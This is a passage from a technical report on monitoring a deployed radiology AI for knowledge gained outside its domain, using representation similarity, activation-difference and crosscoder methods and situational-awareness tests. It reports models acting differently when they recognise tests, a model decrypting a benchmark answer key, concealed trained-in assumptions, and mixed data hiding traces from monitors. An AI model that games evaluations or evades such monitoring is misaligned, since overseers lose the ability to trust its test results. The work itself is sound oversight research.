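None of these studies tests whether a similarity score can detect knowledge gained outside a system's declared domain, and no published experiment seems to. *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (2026) contains half of the necessary design. It trains a language model on new concepts and measures learning by how much the model's score for the right answer rises, but it compares this gain with changes in the model's internal circuits, not with CKA. Researchers could add similarity scores to such an experiment, or apply them to the models that Liu trained with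 and without later Chinese court records, where the difference in content is already known.

### Telling gains from losses

Neither CKA nor Procrustes distance can distinguish widening from forgetting, because both give the same result whichever version comes first. A linear regression between the versions can, at least in simple cases. The overseer uses half the passages to fit a formula that predicts one version's activations from the other's, then tests it on the rest. The result is r², the share of the variation that the formula explains.

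In the example with eleven directions, the current version contains everything the reference version does, so predicting the reference version from the current one gives an r² of 1. Predicting the current version from the reference version gives an r² of 10 ÷ (10 + v), because the original ten directions don't predict the eleventh. This r² is 0.91 for v = 1 and 0.99 for v = 0.1. If the update had removed a direction instead, the first r² would be below 1 and the second would be 1.

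Real results would be less clear, because a current version would also appear to have gained a direction if it computed a more complicated function of information it already had. That function might reflect a new connection between old facts or, equally, a new style of writing. Regression also did badly on the BERT models in Klabunde and colleagues' benchmark, where its correlation with differences in output was 0.02.

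Model stitching tests the same asymmetry by measuring how well a combination of the two versions performs. Testers use a small linear layer to connect the early layers of one version to the later layers of the other, and train only this layer before testing the combined model. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* classifies stitching as a test of whether representations are compatible, not whether they are similar.

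For the radiology model, testers could build both combinations and ask each the same tax questions:

- **Current early layers, reference later layers.** In the simple example, the connecting layer can discard the eleventh direction, so this combination performs as well as the reference version.
- **Reference early layers, current later layers.** The connecting layer has no source for the eleventh direction, so this combination fails the questions that depend on it.

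If the second combination does much worse on tax than the current version but about as well on other subjects, the update has probably added information about tax to the early layers. The testers should train the connecting layer on text about other subjects, so that it doesn't learn tax law itself. They should also try joining the models at several points, because a combination that includes the current version's later layers keeps any knowledge stored there. Stitching is much more work than CKA and again requires questions on each subject, so it is better for following up an alarm than for monthly checks.

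### Setting the threshold from harmless updates

No value of CKA is suspicious in itself. A score of 0.95 would be alarming for a system whose updates usually score 0.999 and normal for one whose updates usually score 0.9. Ding and colleagues' use of random seeds suggests a way to set the threshold, which is to measure how much the score varies when nothing important has changed. For monthly updates, the overseer needs a closer comparison than a network trained from scratch:

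1. Make 19 copies of the reference version.
2. Retrain each on a different sample of radiology corrections, after removing any material from outside the domain, with the supplier's usual settings and a new random seed.
3. Score each copy against the reference version on the test passages.
4. Raise an alarm if a real update scores lower than all 19.

If the real update is also harmless and the supplier made it in the same way, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20. It has a 1 in 20 chance of being the lowest, so the false alarm rate is 5%. A rate of 1% would require 99 copies.

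Scoring twenty subjects separately would raise many more false alarms. One solution is to judge each update only by its most unusual subject. For each subject, the overseer calculates how many standard deviations the update's score lies below the average of the harmless copies, then keeps the largest of the twenty results. Doing the same for each harmless copy gives 19 numbers to compare with the real update's result. The overseer then makes only one comparison a month, with a false alarm rate of about 5%.

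The harmless copies must come from the same kind of training as the real update. A threshold based on reinforcement learning, with scores around 0.94, would flag most supervised updates like those of Shenfeld and colleagues, while one based on supervised updates, with scores around 0.56, would let almost any reinforcement learning update pass. A new base model would probably score below any reasonable threshold, so a low score after such a change would give the overseer no new information.

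Small changes can also accumulate. If the overseer compares each version only with the previous month's, twelve successive updates could each add a small direction without any of them standing out. Comparing with the original reference version is better but may not be enough. In the simple example, adding twelve new directions with v = 0.1 more than doubles the number of directions, yet CKA with the original version is still 0.994. The harmless copies also need as many months of updates as the version under test, because harmless changes accumulate too.

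Finally, the overseer tests what the alarm can detect. They train more copies on the usual corrections plus a known amount of tax law, ask questions to confirm that the copies have learned some of it, and count how many set off the alarm. Repeating this with different amounts shows the smallest amount the alarm can reliably detect. If only 2 of 20 copies that have learned tax law set off the alarm, when about 1 would do so by chance, a month without an alarm is almost no evidence that the system has learned nothing new.

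## Reading what training changed inside the model

A similarity score can show that an update changed a model's representations, but not what the update was about. CKA also ignores any shift that is the same for every passage, even though such a shift can indicate the update's subject. If a supplier has trained the radiology model on tax guides, the model's representations may shift slightly in a "tax" direction even for passages about football. An overseer can translate this shift into words without first choosing the list of concepts that a probe would require.

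The method starts with the activation difference, which is a later model version's representation of an input minus the earlier version's representation of the same input. Calculating it requires the same access as calculating a similarity score. The two versions must also have the same design, so the method doesn't work after most changes of base model.

### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduced a method for reading these differences, the Activation Difference Lens. It has five steps:

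1. Feed 10,000 samples of ordinary web text to both versions and record the representations of the first five tokens in the middle layer.
2. Subtract the earlier version's representations from the later version's, and average the differences at each of the five positions.
3. Translate each average into a list of words.
4. Add a multiple of each average to the later version's activations while it answers ordinary requests, and see how the answers change.
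5. Give the word lists and the altered answers to an AI agent, which tries to infer what the training was about.

Averaging separates a constant shift from changes that depend on the text. If the text-dependent part varies independently between samples, averaging over 10,000 samples shrinks it by a factor of √10,000, or 100. A constant shift one-twentieth as large as the original variation would then be five times as large as the remaining variation.

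For the third step, the researchers used two existing tools. The logit lens treats the difference as if it came from the model's last layer and converts it into token probabilities. Patchscope, which worked better, uses a prompt that repeats a few words in pairs, such as "hello → hello", and ends with a question mark. The researchers replaced the question mark's representation with the scaled difference and recorded which words the model predicted next.

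One model had learned false advice about baking cakes. Its word list included "Culinary" and "masterful". When the researchers added the difference during generation, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with something like a baking manual.

### How often the agent found the subject

The researchers tested the Lens on 33 fine-tuned models, built on seven base models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and six had trained on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. Another six had learned to hide a secret word in a guessing game, and one had picked up a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers.

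The agent was GPT-5, and a smaller model graded its answers from 1 to 5. For the false facts, a grade of 2 required the agent to name the core topic, and higher grades required specific claims, such as an instruction to bake at 450 degrees. The researchers compared this agent with agents that could only send prompts to the two versions and read their responses.

| Agent | Evidence available | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
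|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Lens results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| GPT-5 | Lens results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | Answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |
| GPT-5 Chat | Lens results | 5 | 97% | 60% |
| GPT-5 Chat | Answers only | 50 | 12% | 6% |

With GPT-5, the Lens made the agent more than twice as successful at naming the broad subject (91% against 39%) and about 30 times as successful on details (30% against 1%). The ratio for details is unreliable because 1% is less than one model in 33, so it must rest on very few successes. With GPT-5 Chat, a weaker agent that the researchers ran only once per model, that ratio was 10. Both agents were much better at naming the subject with the Lens.

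These grades don't show how often the Lens would cause a false alarm, because all 33 models had trained on something unusual. An agent told to find a training subject will probably name one even after a routine update.

### How mixed training data hides the trace

The researchers suspected that the shift was a form of overfitting. When every training document covers the same subject, a model can lower its loss by always representing that subject, whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the component of the later version's activations along the average difference with the same component from the earlier version. Loss on the training documents rose in all three models they tried. Loss on ordinary web text fell in two of the three, so the shift had been making those two models' predictions worse on that text.

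If overfitting causes the trace, more varied training data should weaken it. The researchers kept 40,000 documents about a false fact and added up to 80,000 samples of unrelated web text. Even 4,000 samples, one for every ten documents, made the trace much weaker, and in Llama 3.2 1B it fell to baseline levels. With equal amounts of the two kinds of text, no agent averaged a grade above 2.

The models didn't necessarily learn less. The researchers measured belief in the false facts with multiple-choice questions, open questions, and a comparison of a true and a false account. Belief fell considerably in Llama, so part of its missing trace may reflect weaker learning. Belief fell much less in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B, but their traces also faded. An overseer who relied on the Lens could therefore miss an update that successfully taught a model its subject.

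In models trained on harmful advice, adding unrelated chat data weakened the trace, but agents with the Lens still outperformed those without it. The models' harmful behavior also persisted. The amount of unrelated data needed to hide a trace evidently depends on what the model is learning.

Ordinary broad training leaves even fewer detectable traces. When the researchers compared three base models with their chat versions, they found almost none. The main exception was a list of seven Chinese phrases with meanings such as "under the circumstance", which may be unrelated to chat training.

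They also examined three vision-language models that others had adapted to biomedical, food or satellite images. These models are closer to the radiology system, but the adaptation left only very weak traces in them. An agent with only the Lens results still did clearly better than one that could send 50 prompts. When the first agent could also send five prompts, its advantage mostly disappeared, apparently because it wasted them on verbal descriptions of images. A broad domain update can therefore leave some evidence, but an agent can easily overlook it.

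### Reading changes in predictions

Comparing the versions' predictions can reveal training subjects that the Lens misses. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compared the models' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. At each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 ordinary texts, their method finds the 100 tokens whose logits rose most between versions. It then counts how often each token appears:

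score of a token = number of positions where it is among the 100 largest increases

Across these 30,000 positions, random changes would put any one token from a 150,000-token vocabulary on the list about 20 times, so a token that appears thousands of times is a strong signal. The method needs no access to weights. An overseer could also use token probabilities, because at any position the change in log probability differs from the change in logit by the same amount for every token, so the ranking stays the same. The supplier would have to return probabilities for the whole vocabulary, not just the few most likely tokens, and both versions would have to divide text into tokens the same way.

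Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the Lens at every mixture Kocher and colleagues tested, up to two parts unrelated text to one part training documents. Agents that used its results also received higher grades. The researchers then applied Diff Mining to a model that had learned false facts about both cakes and comments in Python code. By grouping tokens that tended to rise together, they obtained one list about baking and another about programming. A third list consisted mostly of fragments in capital letters from the training documents' headings, so a group of tokens can reflect format instead of a subject.

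A harder test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 52 hidden biases. Other researchers had trained it on false claims about what automated scoring systems prefer, such as recipes containing chocolate, and then trained it to conceal the biases. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the 52, including "chocolate". But the Diff Mining researchers used the full list of biases to match tokens to them. Without the list, "chocolate" would still be a useful clue, but "Tech", which they linked to a bias about discussions of technology, would be too general to identify the bias.

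The results also depended on the choice of text. The model's bias applied only to answers in Spanish, and color words appeared when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text. Knowledge of tax law might similarly affect a model's predictions only on text about money or government. An overseer should therefore repeat the comparison on texts about many subjects.

### What monthly updates would leave behind

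Updates to the radiology system would be harder to read than any of these mixtures. If one correction in a hundred concerned tax law, the ratio of other material to tax would be 99 to 1, compared with at most 2 to 1 in the experiments. The other 99 corrections would all be about one subject, radiology, so they would probably leave the strongest trace.

An overseer could try to remove that trace with the harmless copies used to set the threshold for a similarity score, which were retrained only on radiology corrections. Subtracting the copies' average representation from the current version's, instead of subtracting the reference version's, should cancel much of what the two kinds of training have in common. The remainder could still come from a new style of report or a change in the supplier's settings, so the overseer would have to check how much the harmless copies differ from one another.

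When a system is updated gradually, evaluators must choose which earlier version to compare it with. In one of the Lens experiments, the researchers compared models that had learned false facts with the original base models, so the differences also included the effects of all the chat training between the two. Agents did about as well as when they compared each model with its immediate predecessor. This is encouraging for comparisons over many months, but the narrow training had come last, and its subject overwhelmed the effects of the chat training. A comparison across twelve monthly updates might likewise reveal only the most repetitive update. Comparing each version with both its predecessor and the reference version would make this less likely.

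Testing on broad updates is still at an early stage. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that turns activation differences into sentences instead of word lists. The tool identified the secret word for most of the guessing-game models, but the study leaves comparisons of models before and after safety training to future work.

In the meantime, an overseer can find the detection limit the same way as for a similarity score, by training copies of the model on known amounts of tax law. The agent might name tax even for copies trained without any tax law, so it should examine some of those too, without being told which are which.

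### Why a trace isn't proof of knowledge

Even a clear trace shows only that training affected how a model represents a subject, not that the model learned any facts about it. The model with a preference for cats had acquired it from training data that contained only numbers, yet its word list included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) provide a more direct check with control models. They trained models to behave differently when a prompt contained a trigger, such as a rare string of characters. They trained each control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranks tokens by how strongly they match what the changed weights respond to. It often ranked the trigger first or second, but it ranked the trigger just as high for a control that had not learned the special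 behavior, so the ranking reflected the presence of the trigger in the training data rather than the learned behavior.

For the radiology system, the word "tax" could appear because the corrections included invoices. The model may have learned to expect tax-related words without learning any rates or rules. The agents' grades support this explanation, since the agents could usually name the subject but could name a specific claim much less often.

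A trace is therefore most useful for deciding what to test next. If an agent names tax law, the overseer can write clusters of tax questions and put them to both versions. To conclude that knowledge has widened, the overseer needs better answers from the current version, or some other sign that it can use the knowledge. The absence of a trace doesn't rule out widening, because the false facts in the mixed-data experiments often outlasted their traces.

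### Crosscoders

A crosscoder can give a more detailed comparison by breaking the representations of both versions into a shared dictionary of features. A feature is a direction in a representation that ideally corresponds to one concept, such as tax deadlines. For each input, the crosscoder calculates one strength for each feature, most of them zero, and uses these strengths to reconstruct both representations. In the following formulas, f₁ and f₂ are strengths, r₁ and r₂ are the features' directions in the reference version, and c₁ and c₂ are their directions in the current version:

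- reference representation ≈ f₁r₁ + f₂r₂ + … + a constant
- current representation ≈ f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + … + a constant

Training adjusts the directions to make both reconstructions accurate while using few features at a time. If a feature matters only to the current version, its direction r in the reference version should shrink to zero. Researchers compare the lengths of the two directions:

relative length = ½ × (1 + (‖c‖ − ‖r‖) ÷ the larger of ‖c‖ and ‖r‖)

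A value of 1 suggests that a feature exists only in the current version, and 0.5 means that it is equally strong in both versions. An overseer could read the passages that most activate each feature near 1 and look for subjects outside radiology.

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed that the usual method of training crosscoders can falsely label old features as new. The method keeps features sparse with a penalty equal to each feature's strength multiplied by the combined length of its two directions, and this penalty causes two kinds of error.

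The first is shrinkage. In a simplified case, the penalty subtracts 0.3 from each direction's length, stopping at zero. If a feature's true length is 0.3 in the reference version and 1 in the current one, the crosscoder learns lengths of 0 and 0.7. The relative length becomes 1 instead of the correct 0.85, so a concept that has only grown stronger looks new.

The second error comes from splitting a shared concept in two. One shared feature with a length of 1 in each version has a total penalty of 2 when its strength is 1. Two separate features, one for each version, also have a total penalty of 2. The penalty therefore does not favor the shared feature, and the crosscoder's results may indicate that the update removed one concept and added another when nothing changed.

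Minder and colleagues tested for both errors by comparing the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The standard crosscoder labeled 3,176 features as unique to the chat version. For each feature, they calculated what multiple of its direction best explained the activations of each version. If the multiple for the base version is close to zero, the feature is probably new, but if the two multiples are similar, the base version already had it. To identify which error occurred, they repeated the calculation on the crosscoder's reconstructions and on the parts it had failed to reconstruct. Most of the 3,176 features showed signs of at least one error.

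The researchers then used BatchTopK, which limits how many features can be active across a batch of texts instead of penalizing their lengths. Two duplicate features now use up two places where a shared one would use only one, which discourages splitting a concept. Switching to BatchTopK greatly reduced both errors. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also warns that apparent differences between models can come partly from how researchers train the dictionary.

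The remaining features included ones for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal. These are plausible results of chat training, but they mostly concern how a model behaves in conversation, so the experiment doesn't show whether a crosscoder would detect new knowledge of a subject. A crosscoder is also unlikely to learn a feature that its training text rarely activates, so one trained mainly on radiology reports could miss a new tax feature even if neither error occurred.

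## Tests of what a system knows about its operators and its own situation

Ordinary use can supply the radiology model with facts about the hospital, whereas it can learn tax law only if some tax law reaches its training data. The corrections contain doctors' names, habits and complaints. The logs record who uses the system and when. The system prompt, which holds the supplier's standing instructions, may name the hospital and describe its rules. Even an update consisting entirely of chest X-ray reports could teach the model who reads its drafts, which errors those readers tend to overlook, and what a test looks like.

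Researchers use the term "situational awareness" for a system's knowledge of what it is, who runs it and what circumstances it is in, and its use of that knowledge. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) divides situational awareness into five levels. A system at the lowest level can identify itself as a language model. Higher levels cover telling a test from real use, understanding its own training, reasoning about how its outputs affect its future, and predicting its own behavior. A gain at any level counts as widening unless the supplier has declared that knowledge part of the domain, as the supplier might do for the hospital's house style. Standard exams would miss much of this widening because they don't cover facts about a single hospital, such as who works there at night.

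### Stored, supplied or guessed

A model can answer a question about its situation correctly because the fact is in its weights, because the prompt states it, or because it guesses from cues. For example, British spelling and a mention of an NHS number suggest a hospital in the United Kingdom. A longer system prompt, like a fuller document store, can widen the knowledge of the system as a whole, but a better guess from the same cues is a gain in general skill rather than wider knowledge.

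The current year shows how hard these are to separate. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured it in two ways. One was to ask the model directly. The other was to give it the start of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and compare the probabilities of past verbs ("was", "were") with those of present and future ones ("is", "are", "will"):

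implied year = the first year for which present and future verbs are more probable than past ones

In 13 models without instruction tuning, the implied year was within 0.85 years of the end of the training data on average. In instruction-tuned models, the stated and implied years were both within a year of the tuning data's cutoff, so an evaluator could mistake them for a single piece of knowledge.

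A model's stated year and its implied year diverged when researchers tried to change them. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to use a year given in its system prompt, then tested it with every year from 1900 to 2250. The model stated the right year 94.6% of the time, but its implied year matched only 1.7% of the time and never left the range 2019 to 2030. The implied year followed the prompt more often in some newer models, but in none for more than 53% of the years.

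If the supplier puts the date in the system prompt, asking the radiology model what year it is mainly tests whether it reads the prompt. The implied year is better evidence about the weights, and measuring it requires only token probabilities. It rose by two years in both OLMo 2 models when their pretraining moved to a second collection of text. But it can miss an update. When van Adrichem and colleagues tuned eight copies of a model on data with all the years shifted, the stated year moved to within one year of the target in all eight, but the implied year reached the target in only one. Monthly corrections are more like this tuning than like pretraining, so they may contain new information even if the implied year doesn't change.

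A system can also look up a fact. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026), four models with visible reasoning used a clock tool in 157 of 168 responses when the prompt left out the date, while a fifth model did so in 1 of 42. Testers therefore have to disconnect such tools or check the logs of their use.

### Facts that a model has met only in training

A stored fact matters most if it affects what a system does when the prompt doesn't mention that fact. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Taken out of context* with seven invented chatbots. They trained models on descriptions such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German", with no examples of Pangolin's replies. They then asked, in English, how Pangolin would answer a question about the weather. A model passed if it replied in German.

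After training on 300 identical copies of each description, GPT-3 scored at most 6%, compared with 2% before training, a difference the researchers attribute to noise. With 300 paraphrases instead, it scored 17%. When the prompt named only the invented company behind a chatbot, so that the model had to combine two facts, the best score for any model was 9%. Yet even the smallest models learned to recite the descriptions almost perfectly. These models are much weaker than current ones, and accuracy rose with size, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The gap between reciting a fact and acting on it is still a reason to test both.

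In a further experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained some copies of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on all the descriptions and a control group of copies on the same data without any description of Pangolin. They then used reinforcement learning to train both groups to write film reviews as Pangolin. A positive tone earned up to 1 point and writing in German earned 10, but the prompt didn't mention German. After 500 steps, the copies that had been trained on the Pangolin descriptions wrote in German 88% of the time, while the control copies never discovered the larger reward. The two training sets differed by less than 10%, so the Pangolin descriptions are the only plausible cause. A fact learned in one update can evidently change what a system learns in the next.

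### A test with invented facts

The hospital can use a similar design, because it writes the corrections and so controls which facts about itself they contain. The test might run as follows:

1. Invent 80 facts about the hospital that have no bearing on patient care. Give each four equally plausible values and pick one at random. A reporting room, for example, could be called Larch, Rowan, Alder or Hazel. The hospital can then actually give the room that name, so the corrections contain nothing false.
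2. Choose 40 of the facts at random and mention each in the month's corrections, in many different wordings. Keep the other 40 out of everything the supplier receives.
3. After the update, ask four-option questions about all 80 facts. Leave the hospital's details out of the prompt, and disconnect memory and retrieval stores if the supplier allows it.
4. Ask about the withheld facts again with a clue in the prompt, for example that the room shares its name with a conifer.
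5. Ask once more with each fact stated in the prompt, as a positive control.
6. Put all the questions to the reference version too.

The values are random, so without a clue to the withheld facts, a system's expected score on them is at most 25%, however much it knows about hospitals and however well it reasons. The table gives invented results for three versions.

| Version | Taught facts | Withheld facts | Withheld facts with a clue |
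|---|---|---|---|
| Reference version | 25% | 25% | 40% |
| Update that stored the facts | 60% | 25% | 40% |
| Update that only improved reasoning | 25% | 25% | 70% |

If an update also scored well on withheld facts without a clue, they had probably leaked. Otherwise, the withheld facts give the guessing rate, and the tester can estimate how much the update stored:

share stored = (score on taught facts − score on withheld facts) ÷ (1 − score on withheld facts)

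For the second row, this is 0.35 ÷ 0.75, or about 47%. With 40 questions in each group, a difference has to reach about 19 percentage points to stand out from guessing. With 200 in each group, it has to reach about 8. A supplier willing to train two copies can split the facts in half and teach each copy a different half. Every fact then serves as its own control, and the number of answers doubles.

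A positive result shows that the system can learn facts about its operator from the corrections. It doesn't show that the system has learned anything else about the hospital, since real facts may appear only once and in one wording. Testers can estimate how much repetition the system needs to learn a fact by mentioning some facts once, others 10 times and others 100 times.

A negative result could mean that the supplier removes such details before training, which would be reassuring, or that the model stored the facts but doesn't answer questions about them. Testers should therefore include a task that uses the fact, such as addressing a note to the reporting room, and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the four names if they can see them. They should also retire each fact after one round, in case the questions leak.

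### General tests of situational awareness

Most published tests can't use private facts, because they have to work for any model. The best known is the Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine, Chughtai and colleagues released in 2024. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), it covers seven components of situational awareness, including one in which the model classifies a short text as coming from a test or from real use.

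*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) used 400 of these items, including a request for a lecture about a project-planning method. A model has to classify this request from its wording or from having seen the dataset before, because it can't do so from knowing who its operator is. Format also matters. The study tested GPT-OSS-20B with three chat templates (the fixed text that marks where each message begins and ends), and the model seemed less aware of evaluation when the researchers replaced the default template.

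A higher score on the dataset is weak evidence of a wider world model. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports that scores correlate moderately with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which raises doubts about whether the dataset measures situational awareness specifically. It also warns that a model may recognize a public benchmark only because it has memorized it. The more recent *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) uses the dataset's items on telling tests from deployment and checks perplexity for signs that models had trained on them.

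An overseer could compare the gain on this dataset with gains on reasoning tests that involve no facts about AI. If scores on both rise by similar amounts, better reasoning is the simpler explanation.

### Recognizing an evaluation

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) were the first to measure systematically whether models can recognize evaluations. According to Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, the team asked nine leading models whether each of 1,000 transcripts, drawn from 61 sources, came from an evaluation or from real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript gets a higher "evaluation" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The best results were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of models using tools to carry out a task.

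*EvalDetectBench* updates this test with 413 evaluation transcripts and 333 real ones. For each model, the researchers used a fifth of the transcripts to choose up to five questions that best drew out its ability, because a set chosen for one model can work badly for another. The 12 models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. The results from 2025 and 2026 are not directly comparable because both the transcripts and the questions changed.

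Some of the differences come from the test itself. Using a fixed set of questions lowered scores by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between the best and worst models. Every model that judged the transcripts rated those written by Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use. Which model wrote a transcript explained 11% of the variation in verdicts on real transcripts, when it should have explained none. A model can thus gain or lose points for its reaction to another model's writing style, regardless of what it knows about evaluations.

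Even a fair gain could come from knowledge or from reasoning. A model may have learned what published benchmarks look like, or it may notice that a user has supplied suspiciously complete information. To separate these, testers can write new tests with similar cues and see whether the update improves results on those too. If only the published results improve, that suggests familiarity with those tests. An improvement on both could come from either better reasoning or a more general understanding of how people test AI systems.

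### Changes during training

An overseer needs measurements of the same system over time, and few exist. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports one from Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), whose work at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models not to take covert actions. They found that a model mentioned being evaluated more often as reinforcement learning progressed. The increase was large even after training that targeted capabilities and included nothing about covert behavior. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite a similar result from Anthropic, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from voicing such awareness 20% of the time to 80% during training.

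These figures measure how often models mention a test, which can change even when their knowledge does not. Heidari and colleagues measured both the mentions and the knowledge in OLMo 3, a family of open models with published intermediate versions. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they suggested a real user or an evaluation, then checked whether it separated real conversations from MASK, a test of honesty. The probe worked to some extent on the pretrained models, better after supervised fine-tuning, and about as well on later versions. GPT-5.4 also graded 3,000 answers from each version for signs that the model thought it was being tested. The table shows the share of answers with at least a weak sign.

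| Training stage | OLMo 3 7B | OLMo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Preference training | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Reasoning training | 3.2% | 6.1% |

In the larger model, the rate of mentioning a test nearly doubled between supervised fine-tuning and reasoning training, although the probe had stopped improving. The final version writes out its reasoning, which gives it more opportunity to mention a test. Across the six models studied, the probe's score for a prompt correlated only weakly (below 0.19) with whether the answer mentioned a test.

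The grading rules affected the scores even more than the training stage did. For the table, Heidari and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 3 and told the grader to choose the lower score when in doubt. When they had the same answers graded from 0 to 100, between 57% and 67% of the tuned models' answers scored above zero. An overseer who changed the grader or its instructions between versions could easily mistake the resulting difference in scores for a change in the system.

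### An assumption that the model doesn't state

A system may also learn something about its users that it never mentions. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) deliberately created such models in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained Gemma 2 9B on 500 questions and answers in which every answer suited a user of one gender but none stated the gender. They used other examples to train the model to deny knowing it. On new two-option questions, the trained models chose the option that suited that gender about as reliably as a model whose prompt stated the user's gender.

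Ordinary use may not reveal the assumption. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) took a Gemma model trained to hold a similar hidden assumption, that the user is female, and compared it with the original model on 1,000 real user prompts. Neither of the study's two comparison methods found the assumption. The training had worked, since the model showed the assumption when asked, for example, what to wear to a wedding. But on the 1,000 prompts, it assumed a female user no more often than the original model did, even where gender was most relevant.

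Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, looked for the user's gender in the model's activations. An AI agent wrote 25 closely matched sentences that differed in gender, and the average difference between their representations gave a "gender" direction. The researchers then compared the trained and original models' activations on words such as "I" and "my" in a user's prompt, and checked which way the difference pointed along that direction. This identified the gender correctly 94% of the time. A language model trained to answer questions about activations scored 91%, and a method based on a dictionary of features, similar to a crosscoder but for one model, scored 72%.

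The result is encouraging partly because Cywiński and colleagues mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat data, to avoid the exaggerated traces that narrow training can leave. But the test covered only two trained models, one for each gender, so the 94% mostly shows that the reading is consistent across prompts. The researchers also knew which attribute to look for, and there were only two possible answers.

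An overseer with the weights of both versions could use the same method to check whether the radiology model had come to assume that its readers were trainees. The probe would need the usual checks, including a test for clues in the wording. Evidence that the model used this assumption would have to come from its drafts, for example if the current version explained basic terms that the reference version did not.

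### Systems that cannot answer questions

A low score means little if the system can't take the test. Suppose the hospital also has an image classifier that outputs only the probability of a fracture. It can't read a question about its developer, so its failure to answer doesn't show what it has or hasn't learned. It may still have learned to recognize which scanner produced an image and to expect more fractures in images from the emergency department's scanner.

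Testers can look for such knowledge by changing one circumstance at a time. They might take 500 images, replace the marks of one scanner with those of another, and compare the outputs. If the probabilities shift and the change hasn't hidden any part of the bone, the classifier is using information about where it is deployed. This would be a narrow form of situational awareness, and it wouldn't suggest that the classifier has information about being a classifier or being tested.

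Language models with narrow outputs are an intermediate case. The pretrained versions of OLMo 3 almost never mentioned being tested, although a probe could partly distinguish test prompts from real ones. A low score on these tests is more informative if a copy of the system can learn a few invented facts about its operator and then answer questions about them.

### How recognizing a test distorts other measures

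Tests of behavior are useful only if the system treats them like ordinary work. If it recognizes a share r of the test items and responds to those differently, then:

test score = r × (score on recognized items) + (1 − r) × (score on other items)

Suppose the reference version of the radiology model answers 50% of tax questions correctly in ordinary use but 10% when it recognizes a question as a test item, because its training rewarded it for staying within radiology when testers were checking. If it recognizes 10% of the items, its test score is 46%. An update then raises its ordinary score to 70% but also teaches it to recognize half the items, so its test score falls to 40%. The overseer would see a 6-point drop even though the system's score in ordinary use had risen by 20 points.

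Recognizing a test can also raise a model's score. Heidari and colleagues describe a report by Coleman (2026) on Claude Opus 4.6 and BrowseComp, a test of 1,266 difficult web searches. In two cases, after ordinary searching had failed, the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answer key. It tried to do this in 16 other cases and failed.

Researchers still disagree about how often recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. In the studies that Heidari and colleagues review, Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) found that voicing awareness of a test had little effect on how open reasoning models behaved. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that it made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests on a safety test. The result most relevant to updates is from Deckenbach, Puerto and colleagues (2026), who trained models on invented documents about evaluation design. The models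 then scored as safer on safety tests without mentioning that they were being tested, so reading their answers would not have revealed that knowledge gained in training had changed the results.

Other methods have the same weakness. A system could answer a positive control normally and still hold back on the real items. Searching for the best prompt can make requests look less like ordinary work. Surprisal avoids the problem of withheld answers, but it still depends on context, so an obviously artificial passage could affect it. Activations recorded during a test may also partly reflect that the input looks like a test.

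Early evidence suggests that models show fewer signs of knowing they are being tested when the tests are more realistic. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), people rated transcripts for these signs on a scale from 0 to 1. More realistic tests lowered the average rating from 0.62 to 0.26 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.22 to 0.06 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The averages for the more realistic tests come from only three and four rated transcripts, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

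The hospital has an advantage over most testers because it has real requests. It can insert a tax question into some real referral letters, mix these with unaltered letters, and ask each version which ones are tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues argue that a model that can't tell the difference when asked directly is unlikely to notice it unprompted. Their argument assumes that the model answers honestly, which neither they nor earlier researchers have tested. If the current version tells the two kinds of letter apart much better than the reference version did, the hospital should rewrite the altered letters before it compares the versions' scores.

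## What monitoring of deployed systems has caught and missed

Most monitoring looks for signs that a system has become worse, and the best-documented cases began with user complaints. Users have less reason to complain when a system gains knowledge, so an overseer who waits for complaints may never learn of the change.

### Six categories of monitoring

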